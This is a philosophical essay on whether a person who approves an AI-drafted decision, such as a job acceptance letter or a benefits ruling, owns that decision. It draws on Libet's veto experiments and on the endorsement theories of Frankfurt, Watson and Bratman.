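# Does Approving an AI's Proposal Make the Decision Your Own?

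## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People increasingly make decisions by approving something an AI system has drafted. The system writes the reply, ranks the applicants or settles the claim, and a person reads the result and approves or rejects it. Whether the decision then belongs to that person is a question in the philosophy of action, which studies what makes something a person's own doing. The question also matters in practice, because courts and employers often want a person to have made the decision, when sometimes a person has only approved it. Philosophers disagree about the answer, largely because they disagree about whether accepting a choice is enough to make it your own or whether you must also have come up with it.

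### Two cases

A woman is offered a job in another city. Her AI assistant, which reads her mail, drafts a letter accepting the offer and shows it to her above two buttons, "approve" and "reject". She reads the letter and taps "approve". The assistant sends it, and she is going to move.

Her only significant act was to let the letter go when she could have stopped it. She did not write it, choose the reasons it gives for wanting the post, or ask for an acceptance rather than a request for more money or another week to think. Her thoughts while reading could have been anything from careful agreement to relief at having one fewer email to write, and much of the dispute depends on what they were.

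The second case is a claims desk, where an officer at a benefits agency reviews 120 AI-drafted decisions in a six-hour shift. Each draft grants or refuses a claim and gives reasons. She can approve or reverse the decision, but she cannot change the amount, rewrite the reasons or ask the claimant for another document. If she takes no break, she has an average of three minutes per file. Someone or something else has gathered the evidence and decided what counts in the claimant's favour before she sees the file.

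### The approval arrangement and how common it is

Both cases are approval arrangements, in which an AI (the proposer) drafts one or more proposals and a person (the approver) can only accept or reject them. Someone who can also edit the letter or send it back with a note contributes more than approval, as does someone who told the assistant the night before what sort of job to look for.

The strict form is hard to count because most of the available data don't separate it from looser kinds of review. The best evidence comes from software. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people onto a five-level scale. At the middle level, the AI may produce the work, but the work takes effect only after the developer signs off. One level up, the AI decides and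 acts by default, but the developer can veto. The median answer was the middle level. About 74 percent of answers were at that level or lower, 10 percent were at the veto level, and 16 percent accepted full automation. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring, the median was one level lower, where the AI only makes suggestions.

The survey asked developers what they wanted from AI over the next one to three years, not what they do now. Some developers whose answers fell at the middle level also wanted a chance to correct the work, not just accept or reject it. Still, the typical developer in this group seems unwilling to give AI much more autonomy than a required sign-off allows.

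Usage records point to a similar default and some drift away from it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic used Claude to make that estimate, which includes many kinds of human involvement besides approving or rejecting an action.

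A user of such a tool has usually made some decisions before the first request for approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as finished) and about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). If the attributions are roughly right, the typical user resembles a version of the woman with the job offer who had already told her assistant to get her out of town by the spring.

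In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating who proposes from who chooses. They examined the development of their own AI model, using task records from 56 participants. For methods and parameters, the AI proposed and a human selected in 55.4 percent of decisions, and humans made the final choice in 85.5 percent overall. For goals and scope, the AI proposed in only 16.9 percent of decisions, and humans chose in 93.4 percent.

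In the same records, participants declined to adopt only 1.0 percent of the 627 main AI outputs whose outcomes they reported. But more than half of the outputs were substantively revised, usually by the AI after a person had said what was wrong, so most of these people were doing more than approving. The figures come from participants' own reports, and the participants were building the model that the paper presents.

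So it is now common, at least in software and AI research, for an AI to propose and a person to choose. At one end of this pattern, the person only accepts or rejects what the AI proposes. This is probably more frequent in jobs like the claims officer's, where the volume of work leaves little time for anything else, but none of these studies looked at such jobs.

### Five things "my decision" can mean

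"That was my decision" can be a boast, a confession, or a plain statement of who signed the form. The phrase can describe at least five different relations between a person and a decision.

A person causes a decision if it would not have taken effect without something they did. They control it if they can make it go otherwise and know enough to use that ability. Both approvers have a narrow kind of control, veto-only agency, which is only the power to stop what something else has started. A person owns a decision if it expresses their own evaluative standpoint (their view of what is worth doing, and why), so that other people rightly attribute it to them. They are answerable for it if others can fairly ask them for the reasons behind it. They are liable for it if the law or an employer's rules make them bear the penalty or the cost when it goes wrong.

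Part of this vocabulary follows *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), which distinguishes "whose decision was it?" from "who can justify it?" and "who is to blame?". In Zeiser's example, a recruiter named Susan cares about gender balance, sometimes puts team spirit first, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads every application herself, her choice reflects these values. If she instead follows a ranking tool's recommendation without grasping which qualities tipped it, values she never endorsed have shaped the outcome, and the decision is less hers, even though she technically made it. On Zeiser's view, it does not help if the tool happens to weigh candidates just as Susan would have, because a lucky match does not express anything about her.

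The claims desk shows that some of the five can be present without the others. The system drafted one of the afternoon's refusals largely because the claimant had left two jobs within a year. The officer read the summary, saw nothing odd and approved the refusal. She caused it, and she had some control over it, since she could have reversed it. Her control was limited because the summary did not show how heavily the two jobs counted. She does not own the refusal, because she would disagree if a friend said that people who leave two jobs should lose their support.

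The claimant appeals, and the agency passes the file to a colleague who has never seen it. He now owes the claimant an explanation, so he is answerable for a refusal he did nothing to cause. A tribunal overturns the refusal and the agency pays the arrears, so the agency is liable. The officer's supervisor could have pulled the file before the letter went out but never looked at it, so the supervisor had control over the refusal without causing it in any ordinary sense. If the agency disciplines the officer, she becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control.

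Even one of these terms can have more than one meaning. Zeiser defines answerability as the ability to explain and justify what one did. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* reports that the philosopher Maximilian Kiener understands it as the obligation to do so. The officer may well have the obligation without the ability. Saying that others can *fairly ask* her for reasons does not imply that she has any to give.

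The job offer is simpler in this respect, because ownership is the only one of the five relations in doubt. The woman's tap caused the acceptance, and she could have chosen not to tap. She is the one who must explain the move to her family, and who must keep the promise or face the consequences of breaking it.

Similar splits occur in ordinary professional work. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper without being able to evaluate or defend them. The reviewer keeps formal responsibility for a judgment that is not really hers. Ye also describes journalists who fully understand and stand behind an article but still risk losing professional credit once colleagues learn that AI helped with it. These cases are illustrations in a position paper, so they establish that the splits are possible but provide little evidence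 of how common they are.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers limited evidence on whether ordinary observers distinguish these things. In the experiment, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a story about a legal recommendation that turned out badly, then rated the human reviewer on seven-point scales. In one version the AI only searched and organised documents; in another the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors and then confirmed the AI's recommendation. Between those two versions, ratings of the reviewer's ownership fell from 5.66 to 3.88, of control from 5.07 to 3.32, and of responsibility from 5.56 to 3.87. The parallel drop might suggest that observers do not distinguish the three. But the stories described how much the reviewer had judged and how far the reviewer could intervene, so the ownership and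 control ratings partly reflect what participants had been told, as Liu and Li acknowledge. The responsibility scale also mixes blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent error. A fairer test would use a case like the afternoon refusal, which is designed to separate causing from owning.

Ownership is also distinct from authorship, which means having shaped a decision's content rather than having let it pass, and from the feeling of ownership, which is what surveys measure. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents tended to feel little ownership of what they had merely approved. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one of them wrote. Yet some felt strong ownership of things they could not have made alone,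 such as illustrations for their own children's books. For the task that felt like their own, only 42 percent were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63 percent for the other task. The sample was small (52 complete responses) and consisted mostly of heavy AI users whom the researchers recruited through their own networks.

Such a feeling is evidence about ownership, but it can mislead in both directions. A person can be proud of a choice that someone else steered her into, or feel estranged from words that carried out exactly what she wanted. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that writers may accept AI suggestions without fully registering what they are adopting, and that the text may later feel alien to them. The woman with the job offer might reread her letter in a month and wince at its enthusiasm. That would be evidence against her authorship of the letter, but it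 would not settle whether the decision to move was hers.

### Self-government and two rival answers

Owning one's decisions is a matter of autonomy, or self-government. The Greek root described cities that lived under their own laws, and an autonomous person similarly runs her life by her own judgment. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) name two conditions that most accounts of autonomy share, competence and authenticity. Competence means she can plan, remember, control herself and judge. Authenticity means the values she acts on are her own, and not the product of distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

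Buijsman and colleagues add that a person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it everywhere else. The claims officer may govern herself well at home and hardly at all at work. Her competence suffers if nothing warns her when the system is failing, a problem they attribute to AI systems in general. A bad draft then looks as tidy as a good one, so she cannot tell which files need a closer look. Her authenticity suffers if, over a year of approving the system's refusals, she gradually comes to see claimants the way the system scores them. Not every loss of this kind is worth worrying about. Buijsman and colleagues are not much concerned about programmers who can no longer write code unaided, provided they do better with the tool than they did without it.

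One view is that people can govern themselves when proposals come from elsewhere by endorsing what they decide. On this view, most closely associated with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, a decision belongs to a person if she accepts it, on reflection, as one to act on, no matter who thought of it. When she is approving proposals, ownership therefore depends on ratification, which means adopting someone else's act or proposal as one's own, with knowledge of it and the power to refuse. The decision to move is the woman's if she understood what the letter committed her to and judged that she should move. The officer may own some of her 120 decisions and not others, depending on what she understood and accepted in the three minutes for each.

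The rival answer is origination, also called sourcehood, which holds that a decision belongs to a person only if she is its source. Robert Kane defends a demanding version, and Galen Strawson argues that nobody could fully meet such a requirement. More modest versions ask only that the person contribute something to the content of the choice or to the options available. An approver who can only accept or reject contributes to neither. On this view, the woman could read her letter slowly, agree with every line and gladly tap "approve", and the decision to move would still not be hers, because it started with her assistant.

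## The power to stop an action: Libet's experiments and "free won't"

If a decision has to start with the person who makes it, the woman with the job offer may be only one of many people whose decisions fail that test. In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet ran experiments which seemed to show that even a flick of the wrist starts in the brain before the person is aware of wanting to make it. He concluded that conscious will does not start our actions but can stop them, a power that others have nicknamed "free won't". If Libet was right, each of us stands to our own brain roughly as an approver stands to an AI system, and the woman gave up nothing by letting her assistant make the first proposal.

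### Libet's clock

Researchers in the 1960s found that a slow electrical change at the top of the scalp precedes voluntary movements, sometimes by a second or more. They called it the readiness potential. They had to average recordings from many movements to see it. Libet wanted to know when during this build-up the conscious wish to move appears.

*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure Libet used in 1983. The subject watched a spot of light travel round a dial once every 2.56 seconds. She waited for one full turn and then, whenever she felt like it, flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand. Libet asked some subjects to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and a separate recording marked when the muscle became active. After each movement,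 the subject reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Libet called this time W. In other trials, she kept still and reported when she felt a faint pulse on her hand. Libet knew when each pulse had come, so he could check how accurately people read the dial.

*Do We Have Free Will?* reports that the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active when subjects had not planned the movement, and about 1,050 milliseconds before when they had. In both cases, subjects reported first being aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet corrected this to 150 because subjects had placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. With either figure, the brain had been preparing for at least a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to move. The readiness potential came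 before awareness in all nine subjects.

Libet's finding that brain activity begins before the reported intention to move has held up fairly well. Triggiani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of almost 40 Libet-style studies in which, on average, brain activity began 698 milliseconds before movement and the reported intention came 122 milliseconds before it. However, the 698-millisecond figure comes from only six of the published studies.

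The reported times are less trustworthy. In one experiment that Triggiani and colleagues review, subjects pressed a button that they could not feel move, and a beep sounded 5 to 60 milliseconds later. The later the beep came, the later subjects reported having wanted to press. People therefore seem to work out when they wanted to move partly from what happens afterwards. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that Libet's method is inaccurate and may mislead.

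### The veto

Libet thought conscious will could still affect an action, because the wish to move appears 150 milliseconds before the movement, which leaves some time to stop it. In the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex is activating the spinal nerve cells and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene, so he estimated the usable time at about 100 milliseconds.

Libet had two kinds of evidence that people can stop a movement they are about to make. Subjects sometimes reported feeling the urge to move and suppressing it. He had no recordings of these episodes, because the equipment saved brain activity only when a muscle moved. In a separate experiment, he therefore asked subjects to prepare to move at a set clock time and then veto the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds before that time. A large readiness potential built up, and no movement followed.

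Libet also considered whether conscious will might be a trigger that the process needs in order to end in action. He rejected the idea because he knew of no evidence for it, and because people carry out habitual acts without any conscious wish that they can report. On his view, then, an act needs no conscious approval to go ahead. He described initiatives for action as "bubbling up" in the brain, with conscious will letting some through and blocking others.

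Libet thought the power to stop an action suited ordinary morality, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. In his view, people are responsible for what they do about an urge but not for having it, because they can control only what they do.

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* objects, plausibly, that the veto saves only part of our moral responsibility, since doing the right thing sometimes requires acting and not just holding back. The claims officer faces this problem whenever she thinks a draft award is too low, because she cannot raise it.

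### Later tests

A vetoed act is hard to study because there is no movement to time brain activity against. Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To Do or Not to Do*, used participants' own reports instead. According to *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action*, participants pressed a key whenever they chose, but on some trials they held back at the last possible moment. They reported when they had felt the urge on every trial, whether or not they pressed, and Brass and Haggard used these times to align brain scans of completed and cancelled presses.

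Brass and Haggard found that one area of the fronto-median cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was more active when people prepared a press and cancelled it than when they prepared it and went through with it. According to *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, experiments with other tasks point to a wider network that includes parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex. These findings are good evidence that the brain can cancel an act it has prepared, but they don't settle whether a conscious decision starts the cancelling, as Libet's argument requires.

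Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) took up that question in *There Is No Free Won't*. Each of their 14 participants did 560 trials. In each trial, a coloured circle told the participant to press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press it, or choose freely between pressing at once and delaying. Participants had a free choice in 160 trials. Another 240 called for a fast press, with a small payment for beating their earlier speed, so that they would be ready to press and holding back would take effort.

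Participants did not know that they would have a choice until the circle appeared. In the 13 people with usable recordings, average brain activity between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the circle was already stronger on trials where they went on to choose a fast press than on trials where they chose to delay. Filevich and colleagues concluded that last-moment decisions to hold back may depend on unconscious preparation.

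This conclusion is tentative. The participants briefly delayed an action, which is different from cancelling it. Filevich and colleagues also didn't ask participants which option they had chosen on each free trial, but classed the trials as fast or delayed by splitting each person's response times at the median. And a difference between averages could reflect a slight leaning towards speed, which a person might still overrule.

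In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested how late a person can stop a movement. Their subjects played a "duel" against a computer, which *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes. After a green light, the subject waited about two seconds and could then press a button on the floor with her foot at any time. She earned points if she pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random. Later, a program trained to recognise her readiness potential turned it on when it detected that she was about to move.

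Subjects could still cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to start. If the light came later, they moved anyway. So a readiness potential does not commit anyone to moving. An earlier experiment, which *Probing for Intentions* compares with this one, put the point of no return at 130 milliseconds.

These figures are close to the 150 to 200 milliseconds before movement at which Libet's subjects became aware of wanting to move. If they carry over to his experiment, the conscious wish may arrive at about the time when it is too late to stop the movement. A person might be faster to stop on her own initiative, since she would not have to see a red light first. But the duel cannot settle this, because the signal to stop came from the computer, as *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement* (Uithol and Schurger,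 2016) describes. The duel shows that people can obey a late instruction to stop, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can stop on their own initiative.

People's reports about their own vetoes are also unreliable. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants pressed buttons in response to shapes. Occasionally, a change of colour told them to decide for themselves whether to go through with the press. Afterwards they said whether they had had a chance to decide or the signal had come too late. Some of the presses they said they had decided to make were as fast as presses on trials that called for no decision. It seems that they sometimes reported deciding to press when they could no longer have stopped.

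### What the readiness potential measures

Libet took the readiness potential to be the start of a process aimed at a particular movement. In *Free Will and Science*, the philosopher Alfred Mele points out that Libet's data could not show this. The equipment saved brain activity only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same early activity occurred without a movement following it. Mele also argues from reaction times. When people press a button as fast as they can after a signal, the muscle becomes active about 231 milliseconds after the signal on average. If Libet's subjects had formed their intentions 550 milliseconds before moving, those intentions would have taken more than twice as long to produce movement. It seems likelier that the subjects formed their intentions around the time they reported.

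In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different account of what comes earlier. They modelled the brain's readiness to move as a quantity, *u*, that drifts at random until it crosses a threshold, at which point the person moves. Over each short interval of time *dt*, it changes by

du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt.

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving sometime soon, which comes from having agreed to do the task. The term *ku* is leakage, which pulls *u* back harder the higher it gets. The last term is random noise, scaled by *c*. The push alone lifts *u* only to about *I/k*, which is below the threshold. After that, *u* wanders around that level until a run of noise carries it over the threshold.

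The slow build-up then comes from how researchers average the recordings. They line the recordings up by the moment of movement and look backwards. Since movement follows only when *u* has crossed the threshold, every stretch they average ends with *u* rising. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would also produce a steadily rising line, but that wouldn't mean each flood had begun on the first of those days.

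According to Triggiani and colleagues, the model fits both the waiting times in Libet's task and the shape of the readiness potential until about 150 milliseconds before movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, on this account, the decision to move comes at roughly that point, near the time when people report becoming aware of it. If so, the brain activity before the decision is drift rather than a finished proposal that consciousness could pass or block.

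Schurger himself, in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), says only that the readiness potential "may reflect" such fluctuations, and Ota's *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (2020) notes that later work has disputed the model. Some evidence still suggests that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. Triggiani and colleagues describe recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients that let researchers predict a movement with over 80 percent accuracy half a second before the patient reported wanting to make it.

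Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz argue in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that none of the earlier research bears on conscious free will either way. They think that to refute it, researchers would have to show that people settle on a decision without being aware of it, and that anything short of near-perfect prediction may only pick up a tendency. They also complain that the field mostly studies choices that do not matter to anyone. Some evidence on choices that do matter may already exist, since *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments that seem to indicate that the readiness potential is missing before more deliberate choices. Triggiani and colleagues, including Schurger and Mele, are more guarded than the Scientific American article. They accept that brain activity begins before people report an intention,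 but say that its meaning is controversial and that the time of the conscious intention is still hard to determine.

### Two objections to the veto

Even if Libet was right about how actions begin, his veto faces a difficulty, because the decision to stop also happens in a brain. If unconscious activity leads up to the wish to move, it presumably leads up to the veto as well. Mele points out that if this makes the wish unfree, it should make the veto unfree too.

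Libet saw the problem and made two replies. First, he said that a veto controls an act and is not just an awareness of it, and that no theory of mind and brain requires specific unconscious activity to determine the veto. Second, he allowed that unconscious processes might supply the considerations behind a veto, and might be needed for someone to be aware of vetoing, but insisted that they need not determine whether she vetoes. She could still consciously "accept or reject the program offered up" by her brain.

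The first reply relied on the absence of contrary evidence, but an experiment by Filevich and colleagues now provides some. Ota thinks it seems to refute Libet on this point. That is probably too strong, because the experiment can show little about any single choice, but it does shift the burden of proof. Libet's special exemption for the veto was already hard to justify and had no data in its favour.

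The psychologist Max Velmans suggested another solution, that the veto starts unconsciously but is still the person's own choice. Libet found this unacceptable, because we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously in an epileptic seizure. The comparison seems unfair. What someone does in a seizure doesn't depend on what she cares about, whereas the processes that stop her from shouting an obscenity at her professor presumably do. Velmans's suggestion raises a bigger problem for Libet. If a veto that starts unconsciously can be a person's own choice, so can a flick of the wrist that starts unconsciously, and the veto isn't needed to make the flick her own.

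Mele also disputes Libet's claim that the subjects in the veto experiment vetoed a movement they intended to make. Libet had told them in advance not to make it, so they meant all along to prepare and then keep still. A person cannot be settled both on moving at a certain moment and on not moving then. The activity in their brains before the supposed veto was therefore not an intention to move. It may have been an urge, or the brain's ordinary response to imagining a movement.

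Some of Libet's subjects also reported suppressing movements when nobody had asked them to, but by their own account they were suppressing urges. Mele distinguishes an urge, which inclines a person to do something, from an intention, which settles that she will do it. Someone who feels an urge and lets it pass has not overturned a decision, because she had not made one yet. The players in the duel presumably did intend to press, since they wanted the points, and may well have overturned a decision, but they did so in response to a red light that signalled them to stop.

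This correction also applies to approval, since a draft letter is no more a decision to take the job than an urge is a decision to flex one's wrist. Mele describes deciding as "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". If that is what deciding is, the woman's tap could express a decision in the full sense, provided she took the letter as a plan for herself and settled on it. Mele also thinks people decide only when they are somewhat uncertain what to do. A man who unlocks his office every morning intends to unlock it, but he does not decide to. By the end of her shift, the officer may likewise be approving files intentionally without deciding to.

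### From urges to drafts

A tempting argument applies Libet's account of action to the approval of an AI system's proposals. On that account, our ordinary actions start outside consciousness, and consciousness can only stop them. Those actions are still our own, so an action can be a person's own without having started in her conscious mind. On this argument, an AI system's draft is just another thing that started outside her conscious mind.

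The first step of this argument is now doubtful, for the reasons Schurger and Mele give. Even if it is true, the last step fails, because an urge that starts outside someone's consciousness can still start in her. A participant's urge to flex comes from her own brain, and her habits, her mood and her earlier agreement to spend the afternoon flexing her wrist all help to produce it. The assistant's letter may reflect the woman's wishes to some extent, since the assistant reads her mail, but a company built the assistant, and she may share few of the preferences that shaped its draft. Someone who thinks that decisions must originate in the person can therefore accept Libet's account of wrist movements and still deny that the letter began with the woman.

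Some of the other differences favor the approver. Libet's subjects had about a tenth of a second to intervene, too little time to weigh a reason. The officer has three minutes on average, and the woman can leave her letter until the morning. Either could think of an objection, look something up or change her mind. If owning a decision depends on having considered it, a careful approver has a much stronger claim to ownership than Libet's subjects had.

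On the other hand, she has much more to consider. A subject in Libet's experiments who lets a flick of the wrist go ahead knows what she is letting happen, while the letter commits the woman to a salary, a starting date and a city. Three minutes would be ample time to decide whether to stop a wrist movement, but may be far too short to decide on a benefit claim.

What happens if the person does nothing also matters. In Libet's model, the act goes ahead unless consciousness blocks it. In the job offer and claims desk cases, nothing goes out until somebody taps "approve". The approver still has only the power to stop, but she has to act to let the draft through, so her tap resembles the conscious trigger that Libet considered and rejected. His model more closely fits an AI system that acts by default unless a person intervenes.

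Still, some of the neuroscience applies to the officer. Libet conceded that the grounds for a veto might come from the same unconscious processes as the act. The officer's position is similar, because her grounds for reversing a draft come mostly from a summary she did not prepare. If the summary leaves out what is wrong with the decision, she can still reverse it but sees no reason to.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns against using early brain signals to trigger critical actions before a person moves, because she could have used the time saved to reconsider and veto the action. An assistant that sends the letter the instant the woman taps also removes that time, while one that held it for an hour would give her some chance to reconsider. If people in a laboratory can say they decided to press a button when they were too late to stop the press, the officer's sincere statement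 at the end of the day that she decided all 120 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. But this is only an analogy, and we can't infer much about three-minute judgments from errors that take a fraction of a second.

### Whether a veto can make an act one's own

People with alien hand syndrome, a neurological disorder, have a hand that performs purposeful movements they did not intend. They can have the power to stop an act without anything else that usually comes with it. Ota quotes a report of a patient who had just said she would wait for her steaming cup of tea to cool. Her right hand picked up the cup and brought it towards her mouth, and she had to use her left hand to put it back on the table.

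This patient had an effective veto over her right hand. If she were tired one day, let the hand carry on and burned her mouth, we might say that it was partly her own fault, because she could have stopped it. But it would be strange to say that she had decided to drink the tea. Her power to stop the hand makes her responsible for not stopping it, and that responsibility can be serious, since allowing a harm is sometimes as bad as causing it. But it does not make the hand's action her choice.

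Suppose instead that the tea has cooled. She sees the hand reach for the cup, thinks that she would like some tea now, and leaves the hand alone for that reason. This time the drinking is much more plausibly her own. The hand started both movements, and she had the same power to stop each of them, but she judged only this one worth going along with. Philosophers who think that endorsement is enough will say that she owns the action, and those who require origination will reply that the hand still started it.

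Either way, the power to veto an action does not make it one's own. We count a flick of the wrist in Libet's laboratory as the subject's own because she agreed to take part and was doing what she had set out to do, not because she let a tenth of a second pass without stopping it. Being able to reverse the afternoon refusal did not make it the officer's own either. And if the woman tapped "approve" mainly to have one fewer email to write, she is not much better off than the tired patient, though the patient had only a cup of tea at stake.

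## Endorsing a choice one did not draft

One patient lets her hand fetch the tea because she would like some, and the other because she is too tired to stop it. They differ only in what they think of the movement. Philosophers who hold that endorsement is enough think this kind of difference makes a choice a person's own. They agree that the woman with the job offer has to do more than tap a button, but they disagree about how much more.

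### Being moved by the right desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) begins with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Someone can want a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, and also wish she didn't want it. If she wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A creature with no second-order volitions is a "wanton". It may be clever at getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

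Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates it, fights it and always loses, and can say with some justification that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about his craving. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. This willing addict could not have refrained, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

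On this account, the woman's decision is hers if she wants to be moved by the desire that led her to tap. She might have tapped because she wanted the post or because she wanted one fewer email to write, and the letter would read the same either way. Few people would want to choose a city to live in just to avoid writing an email, so if that was her motive, she is closer to the unwilling addict, or to the wanton if she never considered whether she wanted to act on it.

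Frankfurt's standard is not very high, since he allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and can act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought. Suppose the woman's "reject" button was broken and she never found out, because she wanted the post and was glad to act on that wish. Her position would be much like the willing addict's. The power to veto an action is not enough to make it one's own and, if Frankfurt is right, is not necessary either.

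Someone else's part in a choice also need not reduce the chooser's responsibility for it. Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Similarly, the company behind the assistant could be fully responsible for steering the woman towards the job without making her any less responsible for taking it.

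A person might also have doubts about her second-order desires, which raises the question of why one of them should represent her as a whole. In 1971 Frankfurt answered that she can commit herself so decisively that no further question arises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later argued that she must be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. He called someone wholehearted if she is no longer divided about which of her desires to side with. The woman could be wholehearted and still be sad to leave her friends, as long as she was no longer looking for a way to stay.

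Frankfurt (2005) loosens the requirement further in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, where he says that people make their motives their own by accepting them, whether gladly or "in weary resignation", and that acceptance is mostly the default condition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise say that a person can identify with a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, without approving of it. This seems right about much of our inner life. A vain man may not approve of his vanity, but it would be odd for him to say that it isn't his. It is less clear whether weary resignation can also make a letter one's own.

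Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view in the 1970s, added a condition he called procedural independence. A person must have come to identify with her motives without manipulation, deception or anything else that subverts her reflection. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he gave up identification and described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also thought that we can judge autonomy only over long stretches of a life. We therefore cannot use his later account to judge a single tap. The woman's usual practice of examining what her assistant drafts, and changing course when she dislikes it, would count in her favour.

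### Valuing the move

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson doubts that second-order desires can explain, as Frankfurt thought, what makes a desire a person's own. He argues that they are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. A person could also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If a decisive commitment settles the conflict, then the commitment is what matters, and it need not be a commitment to a desire.

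Watson relies instead on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees no value in doing so, not even value that other considerations outweigh. A person's values are the aims and principles that, when calm and honest with herself, she would say make for a good and defensible life. Together they form the standpoint from which she judges the world, and she can reject some of them only by relying on others.

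On Watson's account, the woman must judge that taking the post is what she should do, all things considered, but she need not feel enthusiastic about it. Watson gives the example of a person who is reluctant to move away from her family, and feels guilty at the thought, purely because of her upbringing. If the woman feels this way but judges that she should go, she can tap "approve" reluctantly and still fully own the decision.

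Watson also warns that a desire can affect a person's judgment, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. A warmly written letter might have the same effect. If the woman thinks well of the move only while she is reading about how thrilled she is to accept, her approval is poor evidence of what she values.

Michael Bratman puts more weight on time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, accounts like his start from the idea that agents persist through time, so a person's point of view is more than her current state of mind. For Bratman, it depends largely on her plans and her "self-governing policies", which are general commitments about how much weight to give certain desires when she decides what to do. She might have a policy of not letting money determine where she lives. Bratman thinks such policies can represent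 her point of view because they organise her life over years.

Bratman's woman must therefore approve the letter in line with her policies and take up the move as a plan, one that she will now arrange other things around. If she had long ago resolved to stay near her ailing father and tapped "approve" on a cheerful evening without thinking of him, she might have felt no resistance at all, and the decision would still be out of keeping with the person who has to carry it out. (A policy can also serve as approval in advance of a whole class of proposals, which raises problems of its own.)

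### The ratification argument

These accounts suggest an argument that approving an AI system's proposal can be enough for ownership:

1. The origin of a motive or choice does not settle whether it is a person's own, since many of her own desires arise unbidden.
2. Her reflective endorsement of it does settle this.
3. She can endorse an AI system's proposal as fully as she can endorse a desire.
4. So her decision to accept an AI system's proposal can be as fully her own as a decision that began with one of her desires.

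The claim about origin is plausible. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they have partly caused them. Frankfurt replies that what matters is whether people take responsibility for their characters, not whether they produced them. The woman may have got her ambition from her mother and her love of the sea from childhood holidays, and both are still hers. Such examples show that a person's motives can be her own even if she did not produce them. They do not show that origin never matters, but the argument does not depend on that stronger claim.

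The example of the addicts supports the claim about endorsement, because they have the same craving with the same cause and differ only in their attitudes to it. This claim is more vulnerable because someone could have manipulated those attitudes too, which is a familiar problem for all these theories.

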